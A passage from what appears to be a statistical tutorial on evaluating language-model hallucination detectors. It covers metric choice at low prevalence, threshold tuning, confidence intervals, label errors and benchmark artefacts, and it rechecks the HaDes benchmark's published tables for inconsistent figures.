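Their survey of conference papers shows that researchers mostly choose other metrics. Accuracy appeared in 55.8% of the papers with binary classifiers at ICML, a general machine learning conference, and in 61.3% of those at FAccT, which covers fairness and accountability. At CHIL, a health conference, 78.8% of such papers reported the AUC and 33.6% accuracy. The AUPRC appeared in 27.7% of the CHIL papers, 8.7% of the ICML papers and 2.9% of the FAccT papers. Fewer than 5% of the ICML papers used the Brier score or log loss.

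A language model extracted these figures, and the researchers checked only a handful of papers by hand. They found the counts for accuracy, AUC and AUPRC reliable, but it was sometimes unclear whether a paper used precision and recall as metrics in their own right. There is weaker support for their claim that most real decisions involve uncertain thresholds and no fixed number of flags. In a second language model's classifications, independent decisions were overwhelmingly common, but the researchers left those results out of their summary because the classification required more complex reasoning.

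### Fixed budgets

When staff time is the limit, a reviewer who can check 50 responses a day should take the 50 with the highest scores, so the threshold changes with the number of responses that day. The next table uses the chatbot's five scores and assumes that 5% of each day's responses are hallucinated.

| Responses that day | Hallucinated | Found in 50 checks | Precision | Recall | Score of the last response checked |
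| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 10 | 8.8 | 18% | 88% | about 0.008 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 30 | 60% | 60% | 0.40 |
| 5,000 | 250 | 40 | 80% | 16% | 0.80 |

The classifier is the same on all three days, so a published precision or recall at a fixed budget is hard to interpret without the number of items. On the busiest day, even a perfect classifier would have a recall of only 20%.

Comparing classifiers is easier with a fixed budget because the costs no longer matter. With K flags and P hallucinated responses, there are K − TP false alarms and P − TP misses, and the total cost is

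t(K − TP) + (1 − t)(P − TP) = tK + (1 − t)P − TP.

At a fixed K, only TP depends on the classifier, so precision, recall and net benefit all rank classifiers in the same order, as Flores and colleagues show.

Costs still matter in deciding whether to use the whole budget. On the day with 200 responses, only 27 score above 5%. In the other 23 checks, the reviewer would find 0.8 hallucinations on average, or about one per 28 responses. Someone willing to read at most 20 responses per hallucination should stop after 27.

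Other teams limit the number of false alarms instead of the number of checks. *ML-Powered LDAP Reconnaissance Detection using Weak Supervision* (2026) describes a system that detects attackers searching a company's directory of users and computers. The developers chose the threshold with the highest recall that averaged fewer than one false alarm per customer per day. On the data used to choose it, recall was 57% and the false positive rate was 8%. An 8% rate meets that limit only if each customer averages at most about a dozen harmless items a day. For a chatbot that gives 950 sound responses a day, the same rate would produce 76 false alarms a day.

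False alarms can also do direct harm when a flag triggers an automatic change. *HALMES* (2026) presents a system that intervenes when a model describing images seems likely to hallucinate. The paper sets several limits on the false positive rate and chooses the thresholds with the highest recall within each. The strictest limit led to the fewest hallucinations, and looser limits increased hallucination-related errors.

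### A detector with a 30% false positive ceiling

A limit on the false positive rate that looks reasonable on a test set can still allow far too many false alarms in use. In *The Detectability Gap*, Darshan, A and colleagues (2026) test a detector on LLaDA, a language model that writes an answer by filling in masked text over 128 steps. They set the detector's threshold so that it flags no more than 30% of correct answers over the whole process. The detector can flag an answer before it is complete.

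The next table gives precision, calculated from the published recalls and an assumed false positive rate of exactly 30%. The last column shows the ratio of harm from a miss to harm from a false alarm needed for the detector to beat both flagging nothing and flagging everything.

| Dataset | Hallucinated in the test | Recall | Precision in the test | Precision at 5% prevalence | Useful cost ratios at 5% |
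| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | 50% | 66% | 69% | 10.4% | 8.6 to 39 |
| HotpotQA | 72% | 69% | 86% | 10.8% | 8.3 to 43 |
| PopQA | 62% | 88% | 83% | 13.4% | 6.5 to 111 |

At 5% prevalence, the detector would flag about 320 of every 1,000 answers, and 285 of those flags would be false alarms. A reviewer with time to check only 50 would need a much higher threshold, and the recalls at the 30% ceiling don't show how many hallucinations the detector would find at that threshold.

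Recall would also depend on the kind of hallucination. On TriviaQA, the detector found 92% of hallucinations when LLaDA's repeated answers varied, but only 58% when it mostly repeated the same wrong answer. Darshan and colleagues say that the 30% ceiling should be checked against local needs and the consequences of unnecessary warnings.

### Thresholds tuned on the test set

Choosing the threshold on the same data used to report the results makes a classifier look better than it is. Suppose the five responses just below the chatbot classifier's threshold happen to include three hallucinations. Lowering the threshold past them raises F1 from 43.2% to 45.3% and the G-mean from 84.9% to 87.9%. But five responses with similar scores in new data would contain fewer than one hallucination on average. A developer who tries every threshold and keeps the best result is likely to pick one that scores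 well because of a chance cluster like this.

Chance affects the rare class most, because a single hallucination changes the chatbot classifier's sensitivity by 2 percentage points. F1 and the G-mean depend heavily on sensitivity, so tuning the threshold on the test set can inflate them considerably. The AUC avoids this problem because it doesn't require a threshold.

Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) measured the effect in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, using data on 44,503 people, 10% of whom had major depression. They drew 1,000 random samples at each of four sizes and, in each sample, chose the questionnaire cutoff with the highest Youden's J, which also maximises balanced accuracy. This overstated sensitivity by an average of 6.4 percentage points with 100 people per sample and 1.8 points with 1,000. Specificity stayed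 within 1 point of its true value, and a cutoff fixed in advance did not overstate accuracy.

The usual remedy is to choose the threshold on a separate validation set, fix it, and measure performance on the test set. *Can We Trust Video Hallucination Detectors?* (Chen, Mahmood and Dras, 2026) does this with a validation set of 100 samples. The test result is a fair estimate of performance at the chosen threshold, but the threshold may still be poor if the validation set is small.

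*Verify when Uncertain* (2025) gives a mathematical guarantee for a hallucination detector with two thresholds. With high probability, the AUC on the test set is at most 2ε below the AUC on the validation set, where

ε = √((log of the number of threshold pairs tried) / (size of the smaller class)).

If developers try 100 pairs on a set with 50 hallucinations, ε is about 0.30, so the guarantee only limits the fall in AUC to 0.61, which is useless. Reducing ε to 0.05 would require about 1,840 hallucinations, or nearly 37,000 responses at 5% prevalence. The actual drop is usually much smaller than this worst-case limit, but the formula shows that adding only sound responses doesn't help.

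A separate validation set also can't correct for differences between its data and real use. *WildTrace* (2026), a benchmark for detecting which texts a model was trained on, finds that thresholds work best when the validation data resemble the test data and worse when the two come from different sources. It adds that developers can rarely get closely matching data.

A threshold chosen at one prevalence can perform poorly at another, even if nothing else differs. On a validation set where half the responses are hallucinated, flagging the top four of the chatbot's five score groups gives the highest F1, 84.6%. On the real responses, where 5% are hallucinated, the same threshold gives an F1 of 30.9%, about half the 61.0% that a better threshold would give.

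## Small samples, wrong labels and scores that cannot be compared

The chatbot test set has 1,000 responses, but only the 50 hallucinated ones count toward sensitivity. The classifier caught 40 of them, or 80%. The same classifier might catch 36 or 44 of another 50 by chance, so the 80% needs a margin of error.

The standard error is the typical distance between a measured share and the true one. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* (Nicholls, 2014) gives the usual formula for a share p of n items, √(p(1 − p)/n), which comes to 5.7 percentage points for the classifier's sensitivity. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from 69% to 91%. The Wilson interval, which is more accurate in small samples, runs from 67% to 89%. The next table gives Wilson intervals for four metrics.

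| Metric | Sample | Value | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity | 50 hallucinated responses | 80.0% | 67% to 89% |
| Specificity | 950 sound responses | 90.0% | 88% to 92% |
| Precision | 135 flagged responses | 29.6% | 23% to 38% |
| Accuracy | 1,000 responses | 89.5% | 87% to 91% |

Halving the interval for sensitivity would take about four times as many hallucinations. At 5% prevalence, that means labelling 4,000 responses.

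The simple formula gives unreliable intervals near 0% and 100%. Gupta and Buscaldi's cautious detector found one of 57 onset tokens, and the formula puts its recall between −1.7% and 5.2%, even though recall can't be negative. The Wilson interval is 0.3% to 9%.

### The standard error of the AUC

Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, provide a similar formula for the AUC. With A for the AUC, P for the number of positives and N for the number of negatives, the standard error is the square root of

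[A(1 − A) + (P − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (N − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (P × N).

Q₁ is the probability that two random positives both outscore a random negative, and Q₂ is the probability that a random positive outscores two random negatives. Both depend on how the scores are distributed, but Hanley and McNeil found that a simple model usually gives a good, slightly conservative approximation: Q₁ = A / (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A). For an AUC of 0.85, these are 0.739 and 0.781.

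| Hallucinated | Sound | Standard error of an AUC of 0.85 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 950 | 0.0345 |
| 50 | 4,950 | 0.0343 |
| 100 | 950 | 0.0246 |
| 200 | 3,800 | 0.0172 |

Adding 4,000 sound responses hardly changes the standard error, while adding 50 hallucinated ones reduces it by more than a quarter. With 950 sound responses, evaluators can already estimate quite precisely what share of them each hallucinated response outscores. But they average these shares over only 50 hallucinated responses, and a different 50 could be easier or harder to detect. Nicholls splits the variance (the squared standard error) into a part for each class, and in the first row about 98% of it comes from the hallucinated responses.

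An AUC of 0.85 on the chatbot's test set would therefore have a 95% interval of roughly 0.78 to 0.92, wide enough to cover many of the differences between published detectors. Hanley and McNeil calculate that researchers need 176 positives and 176 negatives per detector for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true AUCs of 0.825 and 0.900. With unlimited negatives, their method would still require about 135 positives.

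### Comparing two classifiers on the same responses

Those sample sizes assume a separate test set for each detector. Evaluators usually run both detectors on the same responses, which makes smaller differences in AUC detectable because responses that are hard for one detector are often hard for the other. *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests* gives the variance of the difference between the two AUCs as the sum of their variances minus twice their covariance. *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983) explains how to estimate the correlation between them.

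Suppose two AUCs each have a standard error of 0.0345. If they are uncorrelated, their difference has a standard error of 0.049, so a lead of 0.05 is about one standard error and could easily be due to chance. If their correlation is 0.8, the standard error of the difference is 0.022, and the same lead is 2.3 standard errors.

The same applies to recall. If one classifier catches 40 of the chatbot's 50 hallucinations and a second catches 34, the second's recall is 12 points lower. The uncertainty of that difference depends on which hallucinations each classifier catches.

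| | Caught only by the first | Caught only by the second | Standard error | 95% interval for the difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The second finds nothing new | 6 | 0 | 4.6 points | 3 to 21 points |
| Each finds some the other misses | 13 | 7 | 8.9 points | −5 to 29 points |

Each standard error is the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences divided by the square root of the number of items, a formula that *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) takes from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). A reader who knows only that the recalls are 80% and 68% can't tell the two cases apart. Researchers can solve this by publishing their predictions for each item.

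Evaluators can use a paired bootstrap for metrics such as F1 or the AUPRC, which have no simple formula for a confidence interval. They draw 1,000 responses from the test set with replacement, calculate the metric for both classifiers on those responses, and record the difference. They repeat this a few thousand times and take the middle 95% of the differences as the interval. If the interval excludes zero, one classifier's lead is unlikely to be due to chance in the selection of responses.

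The bootstrap can't make up for a lack of positives. If a large test set had only three hallucinations, about 5% of the draws would contain none, and recall would be undefined for those draws. If all the hallucinations in the test set are easy to detect, the ones in every draw will be too.

Large benchmarks also need a correction for the number of comparisons. The 16 detectors in OpenHalDet form 120 pairs, so about six pairs would differ significantly at the usual 5% level even if all the detectors were equally good. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, adjusts for this across all pairs, including any the researcher did not plan to report.

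### Why tokens from one response belong together

The formulas so far assume that items are independent, but tokens from the same response are not. Suppose a test set contains 100 hallucinated spans of ten tokens each, and a detector flags either all of a span or none of it. It flags 80 spans, so its recall is 80% on 1,000 tokens. Treating the tokens as independent gives a standard error of 1.3 points. But there are only 100 separate outcomes, one per span, so the correct standard error is 4 points.

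*Adding Error Bars to Evals* corrects for this by adding a term for pairs of items in the same cluster:

clustered SE² = ordinary SE² + (1/n²) × sum of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄).

Here s is 1 for a caught token and 0 for a missed one, s̄ is the average of s, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different tokens in the same span. In the example, this gives 0.00016 + 0.00144 = 0.0016, whose square root is 0.04, or 4 percentage points.

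A bootstrap can account for related errors by drawing whole clusters, as *evalci* does. For token-level detectors, the cluster should be the response, because one response can contain several related errors. The 10,985 tokens that Gupta and Buscaldi labelled in SmolLM2's output come from far fewer responses, so an interval that treated the tokens as independent would probably be too narrow. Similarly, *Artificial Intelligence for Breast MRI Lesion Classification* warns that the Hanley–McNeil formula may understate uncertainty when one patient has several lesions.

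*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) draws whole questions because paraphrases of one question are not independent. It also cites a finding that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. If a standard error is half what it should be, a "95%" interval contains the true value only about two thirds of the time.

### What label errors do to a rare class

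Larger samples don't fix wrong labels. Suppose reviewers mistakenly label 2% of the chatbot's 950 sound responses as hallucinated. That adds 19 false labels to the 50 correct ones, so 28% of the hallucination labels are wrong. A perfect classifier would flag only the 50 real hallucinations and appear to have a recall of 50 / 69, or 72%. The next table assumes that the 19 errors are random.

| Metric | Perfect classifier, correct labels | Perfect classifier, 19 wrong labels | Chatbot classifier, correct labels | Chatbot classifier, 19 wrong labels |
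| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 100% | 98.1% | 89.5% | 88.0% |
| Recall | 100% | 72.5% | 80.0% | 60.7% |
| Precision | 100% | 100% | 29.6% | 31.0% |
| F1 | 100% | 84.0% | 43.2% | 41.1% |
| G-mean | 100% | 85.1% | 84.9% | 73.9% |
| AUC | 1.000 | 0.862 | 0.901 | 0.791 |

Accuracy hardly changes, while recall and the AUC fall sharply. With 500 sound and 500 hallucinated responses, the same 2% error rate would produce only 10 wrong labels among the 510 responses labelled as hallucinations, and a perfect classifier would appear to have a recall of 98%. The opposite mistake matters less when there are only 50 hallucinations, because labelling 2% of them as sound affects a single response.

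An error rate of 2% is optimistic for difficult material. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRIVIA+, a benchmark of answers that models wrote from supplied documents, some of them very long. After two rounds of training, individual annotators were correct about 77% of the time, and when two agreed they were correct about 89% of the time, so the team collected up to six votes per item. If reviewers mislabelled just 5% of the chatbot's sound responses, nearly half of the responses labelled as hallucinations would actually be sound.

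Random errors in the labels usually make a good detector look worse, but errors that the detector also makes can make it look better. Chen and colleagues gave a language-model judge three worked examples in its prompt and tested it against several sets of labels.

| Test labels | F1 of the judge | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human-verified | 0.692 | 73.8% |
| Written by a language model | 0.929 | 93.0% |
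| Human-verified, 15% flipped at random | 0.613 | 65.6% |

The model-written labels agreed with the human ones only 74.9% of the time. A judge without the three examples has the same accuracy, so the labels are probably that judge's verdicts. The F1 of 0.929 would then mostly measure how often two versions of the same judge agree.

### Labels from word overlap

Many researchers have labelled answers automatically with ROUGE, a measure of word overlap designed for summaries. They compare each answer with a reference answer and label it hallucinated if the overlap is below a threshold. In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak and colleagues (2025) tested this practice with a threshold of 0.3 on three question-answering datasets.

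Three people checked each of 200 answers, in a sample that deliberately included cases where ROUGE and a language-model judge disagreed. ROUGE had a recall of 95.7% but a precision of only 40.1%, so most of the answers it labelled hallucinated were correct. The judge had the same recall and a precision of 73.6%. ROUGE would probably do better on a random sample, but answers longer than 100 tokens consistently scored below the threshold for a correct answer, whether or not they were true.

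The team then measured the AUC of six detectors against both kinds of label. The next table shows the scores of three detectors on Mistral 7B's answers, averaged over the three datasets except in the first row.

| Detector | AUC with ROUGE labels | AUC with judge labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perplexity, NQ-Open dataset only | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Perplexity | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Eigenscore | 0.817 | 0.656 |
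| Semantic entropy | 0.782 | 0.712 |

The first row is the paper's headline result, a drop of "45.9%", which is the loss of 0.268 divided by the lower AUC. Relative to the original AUC, the drop is 31%, but perplexity lost about three quarters of its lead over random scores. The new labels also changed the ranking. Eigenscore was ahead of semantic entropy with ROUGE's labels and behind it with the judge's. The effect depends on the model, though. On answers by Llama 3.1 8B, three of the six detectors had a slightly or clearly higher average AUC with the judge's labels.

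Answer length explains part of the inflation. Eigenscore, which measures how consistent a model's internal states are across repeated answers, has a 0.89 correlation with answer length on Mistral. If ROUGE labels long answers as hallucinated and a detector gives long answers high scores, the two will agree even when the answers are true. Janiak and colleagues also lengthened Mistral's answers by repeating their sentences. With four repetitions, the AUC on NQ-Open rose from 0.852 to 0.964.

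They then used answer length as a detector. With judge labels, the average length of several answers to the same question had a mean AUC of 0.713 on Mistral, higher than four of the five established or proposed detectors in that comparison and slightly below semantic entropy's 0.732. The wrong answers did tend to be longer, so length is not purely an artefact. But a detector that needs access to a model's internal states should outperform answer length to justify that requirement.

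### Three checks on a high AUC

A test set can also contain clues to its own labels. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, evaluated 22 detection methods on six datasets. They report that four of the datasets put the text of the answers in the prompt, which lets a method score well by recognising differences in wording. To find such cases, they applied three checks to AUCs above 0.85:

- They drew 1,000 bootstrap samples and required the lower end of the 95% interval to be above 0.80.
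- They shuffled the labels 30 times, after which the average AUC should be close to 0.5.
- They ran a baseline that compares only the wording of the answers, and required the method to beat it by more than 0.05.

Of the eight results in the verification table, three passed, two passed only in part, and three were artefacts. One result of each kind shows which check decided the outcome. DRIFT is a classifier trained on how a model's internal states change between layers, and CAA compares those states with the average difference between correct and hallucinated answers.

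| Dataset and method | AUC | 95% interval | Shuffled labels | Wording only | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HaluBench, DRIFT | 0.915 | 0.889 to 0.938 | 0.500 | 0.771 | Validated |
| HaluEval, DRIFT | 0.910 | 0.885 to 0.934 | 0.495 | 0.975 | Partial |
| HaluEval, CAA | 1.000 | 1.00 to 1.00 | 0.500 | 0.975 | Artefact |

CAA passes the first two checks perfectly. Those checks can rule out luck, but a method that infers the label from the wording will do just as well on every bootstrap sample, so only the third check reveals the problem. A more direct test by Hussain and Kantarcioglu supports the same conclusion. When they let the model write its own answers to the HaluEval questions, DRIFT's AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.62.

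Their verification is incomplete. The main results table has 16 AUCs above 0.85 for the methods, but the verification table covers only eight results, and three of those disagree with the main table. In the worst case, the AUC is 0.970 in one table and 0.54 in the other. The third check can also miss a shortcut. CAA scored 1.000 on a medical dataset where the wording baseline scored 0.71. That lead of 0.29 should pass the check, but they report it with a minus sign and label the result an artefact. That label is probably right, because CAA relies on paired answers written with the reference in view, but the wording baseline did not reveal the shortcut.

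The paper says that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, although its main table also includes scores of 0.39 and 0.78. With 500 responses, a useless method would score between about 0.45 and 0.55 in 95% of samples. With the fifth of the responses that the paper sets aside for testing, the range would be about 0.38 to 0.62. A score of 0.57 is therefore weak evidence that a method can detect hallucinations, especially when it is the best of many. But hallucinations in RAGTruth can be detected, since three of the judges that Liu, Xue and colleagues tested had a balanced accuracy of about 83% there.

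### One prediction, many scores

Even with good labels and no shortcuts, two scores with the same name may not be comparable. Belikova and Rykov treat every score as a property of a detector and a benchmark together. They consider scores from two benchmarks directly comparable only if the benchmarks are similar enough in their definition of a hallucination, unit, labels, metric, mix of items, and method for converting a detector's output into the benchmark's format.

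In their clearest example, a single prediction scores anywhere from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the annotations mark characters, words, entities or sentences, and on the metric used for each. An invented case shows how this happens. A model writes "The tower opened in 1899", and only the year is wrong. The annotator marks "opened in 1899", and the detector flags "1899".

| Metric | Score |
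| --- | --- |
| F1 for exact spans | 0 |
| Character overlap (shared characters / all marked characters) | 0.29 |
| F1 for characters | 0.44 |
| F1 for words | 0.50 |
| F1 for sentences | 1.00 |

*Enoki* (2026) notes that annotators frequently mark a phrase containing the hallucination instead of the smallest wrong part. Most of the metrics then penalise a detector that marks only the wrong part, even though it located the error more exactly than the annotator did.

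To measure how much annotators disagree, Belikova and Rykov scored each person's marks against the majority view of the others on 154 English examples from the Mu-SHROOM benchmark. The average F1 was 0.653 for characters and 0.288 for exact spans. A detector with a character F1 of 0.65 on that benchmark might therefore be about as good as a human annotator, although the score looks mediocre.

Belikova and Rykov propose another metric, Span Coverage F1, which counts a flagged span as correct if it lies entirely inside a marked one. The detector in the example would score 1. But flagging just one character in every marked span also scores 1.000, while covering only 3.1% of the marked characters on average. They therefore recommend reporting the metric alongside a measure of overlap.

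### How the benchmark was built

Chen and colleagues list seven properties that a hallucination benchmark should have. They consider two essential: hallucinations that arose naturally and test labels that people have verified. The others are long source documents, training labels with realistic errors, hallucinations that contradict the source as well as ones that add to it, a variety of models, and a variety of subject areas. None of the 23 earlier benchmarks they reviewed has all seven. Their own does, as expected, because they chose the criteria. Their experiments, in which they fine-tuned the same model separately on three benchmarks, show why it matters that hallucinations arise naturally.

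| Benchmark | Hallucinations | Hallucinated in the test | F1 | F1 of flagging everything | Balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HaluEval | Written on request | 50% | 0.996 | 0.67 | 99.6% |
| RAGTruth (questions) | Natural | 18% | 0.671 | 0.31 | 81% |
| TRIVIA+ | Natural | 35% | 0.663 | 0.52 | 74% |

The last two columns, and the prevalences for RAGTruth and TRIVIA+, are calculated from the published precision, recall and accuracy. The near-perfect result on HaluEval mostly shows that hallucinations written on request are easy to recognise. This fits the result in *PARALLAX*, where a comparison of wording scored 0.98. The F1 scores on RAGTruth and TRIVIA+ are almost equal, but the detector did considerably better on RAGTruth, where the baseline is lower.

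Class imbalance can also make detectors seem to agree. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared several automatic measures of hallucination on datasets with human labels. On two sets of dialogues, two of the measures shared more than 80% of their correct verdicts and also overlapped heavily with the more accurate measures. But at the thresholds that gave the best weighted F1, these two measures labelled every response as hallucinated, which was usually correct because most responses in those sets were hallucinated.

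## Reading a published table: the HaDes benchmark

The hallucination-detection benchmark HaDes is useful for practising reading these metrics. Its results tables list accuracy, precision, recall, F1, the G-mean, the AUC and a form of the Brier score side by side. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Token-level Reference-free Hallucination Detection Benchmark for Free-form Text Generation*, tested small language models that are now mainly of historical interest. But they reported enough figures to check one against another, and a few are wrong.

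### Altered Wikipedia text

In HaDes, a classifier must decide whether a marked word or phrase in a passage is a hallucination. In one passage, a woman gives birth to her first child in 1933, but her friends attend her funeral in July 1926. The marked word is "funeral", and the correct label is "hallucination".

The team made such passages from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. They hid single words or names and used BERT, an early language model that fills gaps in text, to choose each replacement from its ten most likely candidates. They made 20 altered versions of each text and kept the one that another model, GPT-2, rated most fluent. Four annotators, or up to six if they disagreed, then compared each replacement with the original wording. The team kept the 10,954 items (out of 12,719) on which the annotators reached a consensus.

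Liu, Zhang and colleagues had first tried to label text that GPT-3 wrote freely, but annotators struggled to agree without an original to compare it with. Altering real text solved that problem, but *UHGEval* (2023), a benchmark for Chinese language models, objects that errors made this way differ from the errors in a model's free output.

In the early rounds of annotation, about 90% of the items were hallucinated. The team wanted classes of similar size, partly to get a better picture of each detector's ROC curve. In later rounds, they therefore trained a detector on the labels collected so far and discarded many of the new items it flagged. If they keep a share s of the flagged items, the classes are equal when

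s × TP + FN = s × FP + TN, which gives s = (TN − FN) / (TP − FP).

This kind of rebalancing also changes how hard the items are. Suppose 900 of 1,000 candidates are hallucinated, and the detector has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 70%. The formula gives s = 25 / 825, so the team would keep 3% of the flagged items. About 71 hallucinated items would remain, including all 45 that the detector had missed. On the balanced set, the same detector would have a sensitivity of 37% and a specificity of 99%. The figures may be less extreme for a detector trained on the finished dataset, but its recall on each class may still be quite different on unselected text.

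After 14 rounds, 54.5% of the items were hallucinated, so the labels were nearly balanced. Liu, Zhang and colleagues included the G-mean because it is useful for imbalanced labels, but for all nine detectors they tested, it is within about two percentage points of accuracy.

### The printed figures

The next table gives seven of the nine rows. Logistic regression and the support vector machine (SVM) are simple classifiers that use features such as a word's probability and its part of speech. The others add a small trained classifier to a pretrained language model. "Offline" detectors use the text on both sides of the marked words, while "online" detectors use only the text before those words, as they would if they ran while a model was generating text. All figures are percentages.

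| Detector | Accuracy | G-mean | "BSS" | AUC | Recall, not hallucinated | Precision, hallucinated | Recall, hallucinated | F1, hallucinated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression, offline | 62.25 | 60.77 | – | – | 72.08 | 62.10 | 51.24 | 60.33 |
| SVM, offline | 63.67 | 61.50 | – | – | 76.18 | 65.05 | 49.65 | 56.31 |
| BERT, offline | 71.92 | 71.95 | 19.06 | 78.63 | 71.29 | 69.31 | 72.61 | 70.92 |
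| RoBERTa, offline | 72.83 | 70.94 | 18.78 | 78.72 | 74.76 | 71.43 | 70.67 | 71.05 |
| XLNet, offline | 72.33 | 71.39 | 18.79 | 78.93 | 80.13 | 74.07 | 63.60 | 68.44 |
| GPT-2, online | 71.58 | 70.98 | 19.13 | 77.71 | 77.29 | 71.93 | 65.19 | 68.40 |
| BERT, online | 71.00 | 70.43 | 18.66 | 78.83 | 76.50 | 71.12 | 64.84 | 67.84 |

An apparent disagreement between two metrics may be only a misprint or a misnamed column. It is therefore safer to work out the class sizes, check that the figures are consistent with each other, and check that each metric's name matches its formula before comparing the detectors. The last step is to recalculate the figures for the prevalence expected in use.

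### Recovering the class sizes

The paper gives the size of the test set, 1,200 items, but not the number of hallucinated items in it. A reader can work this out because accuracy is an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by prevalence. Solving for the prevalence gives

π = (specificity − accuracy) / (specificity − sensitivity).

For offline XLNet, this is (80.13 − 72.33) / (80.13 − 63.60) = 0.472, or 566 of the 1,200 items.

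Eight of the nine rows give 566 to the nearest whole number. Offline BERT gives 573 because its two recalls are only 1.3 points apart, which magnifies the effect of rounding in the second decimal place. Allowing for rounding, that row shows only that the number is between 564 and 581. Baygin and colleagues, who use the same formula, give a more extreme example with an accuracy of 0.90, a sensitivity of 0.91 and a specificity of 0.90. Those rounded figures are consistent with any prevalence from 0 to 100%. The formula works best when a row's two recalls are far apart.

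Multiplying each class's recall by its size gives the number of items classified correctly. XLNet flagged 63.60% of the 566 hallucinated items, which is 360, and left 80.13% of the other 634 unflagged, which is 508.

| XLNet, offline | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hallucinated | 360 | 206 | 566 |
| Not hallucinated | 126 | 508 | 634 |
| Total | 486 | 714 | 1,200 |

These counts reproduce the rest of XLNet's label-based figures. For example, its precision is 360 / 486 = 74.07%, as printed.

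The class sizes also give the baselines missing from the paper. A detector that flags nothing would have an accuracy of 52.8%, and all nine detectors beat that. A detector that flags everything would have an F1 of 64.1% on the hallucinated class. Logistic regression and the SVM both have a lower F1 than that, even though their accuracies are 9 and 11 points above the 52.8% baseline.

The recovered prevalence of 47.2% is so far from the 54.5% for the whole dataset that a random split would very rarely produce it. The documentation that Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) published with their code includes sample results for the validation set, which give a prevalence of 48.7%. The split may not have been random, or someone may have reversed the two classes, either in the tables or in the overall figure. If the classes are reversed in the tables, the test prevalence is 52.8%, which a random split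 could easily produce, and XLNet finds 80% of hallucinations instead of 64%. The calculations here follow the printed headings, but anyone relying on these recalls should count the labels in the data.

### Figures that do not fit together

Offline RoBERTa's recalls are 70.67% and 74.76%, so its G-mean should be

√(0.7067 × 0.7476) = 72.69%.

The table wrongly gives RoBERTa's G-mean as 70.94%, and the error affects one of the paper's conclusions. Liu, Zhang and colleagues argue in a footnote that no pretrained model is the obvious offline winner, listing RoBERTa as best on accuracy, XLNet on F1 for sound items, and BERT on the G-mean. With the correct value, RoBERTa leads on the G-mean too, ahead of BERT's 71.95%. There may still be no clear winner, since RoBERTa labelled only 11 more of the 1,200 items correctly than BERT did, and six more than XLNet.

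The table has a larger error in the row for logistic regression. With a precision of 62.10% and a recall of 51.24%, its F1 on hallucinated items should be 56.15%, but the printed value is 60.33%. A reader can spot the error without calculating F1, because F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall and can't exceed their ordinary average, which is 56.67% here. The printed F1 puts logistic regression four points ahead of the SVM, but the correct value puts it slightly behind.

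The nine rows contain 72 figures that depend only on the labels. Rebuilding each confusion matrix reproduces 69 of them exactly. The third mismatch is trivial, an F1 of 73.22% that should be 73.21%. Calculating F1 from the rounded precision and recall, instead of from the counts, gives 73.22%.

*Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (Fazekas and Kovács, 2023) generalizes this check. Given the class sizes, a program tries every possible number of true positives and true negatives and keeps the pairs that reproduce all the reported scores, allowing for rounding. HaDes has 567 × 635, or about 360,000, possible pairs. Only one pair, 360 true positives and 508 true negatives, fits offline XLNet's row, and no pair fits offline RoBERTa's. *mlscorecheck* (2023) describes an open-source Python package that automates such tests for 20 common classification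 scores.

The test doesn't involve chance, so if no pair fits, either a score is wrong or the reader has made a wrong assumption about the experiment. A common mistake is to assume that the scores come from a single confusion matrix when researchers have averaged them over several training runs or parts of the data. Averaging can make correct scores look inconsistent. For example, the average of several G-means can be lower than the G-mean of the average recalls.

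Averaging probably doesn't explain RoBERTa's G-mean, though. The recalls in every row correspond to whole numbers of items (for RoBERTa, 400 of 566 and 474 of 634), while averages over five runs would usually give fractions of an item. The printed rows therefore almost certainly come from single runs.

The number of decimal places also matters. Baygin and colleagues find nine confusion matrices that fit an accuracy of 0.89, a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90 on a set of 100 positives and 900 negatives. With two more decimal places, only one matrix fits. HaDes's percentages have two decimal places, which is enough to reveal errors that would not be visible in whole percentages.

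Errors like these are common. In *The Prevalence of Errors in Machine Learning Experiments*, Shepperd, Guo and colleagues (2019) tried to rebuild the confusion matrices behind 2,456 results from 49 papers on predicting software defects. They found 262 inconsistent results and could not check another 715 because the papers reported too little. Sixteen papers had at least one inconsistent result. The sample covers one field and is not random. The causes could range from typing slips to flawed experiments.

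*Hallucination Detection and Hallucination Mitigation* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2024) reprints both HaDes tables with the wrong G-mean and F1. It also introduces a new error, giving RoBERTa's offline recall on sound items as 74.46% instead of 74.76%. A recall of 74.46% is impossible with 634 sound items, because 472 correct would give 74.45% and 473 would give 74.61%.

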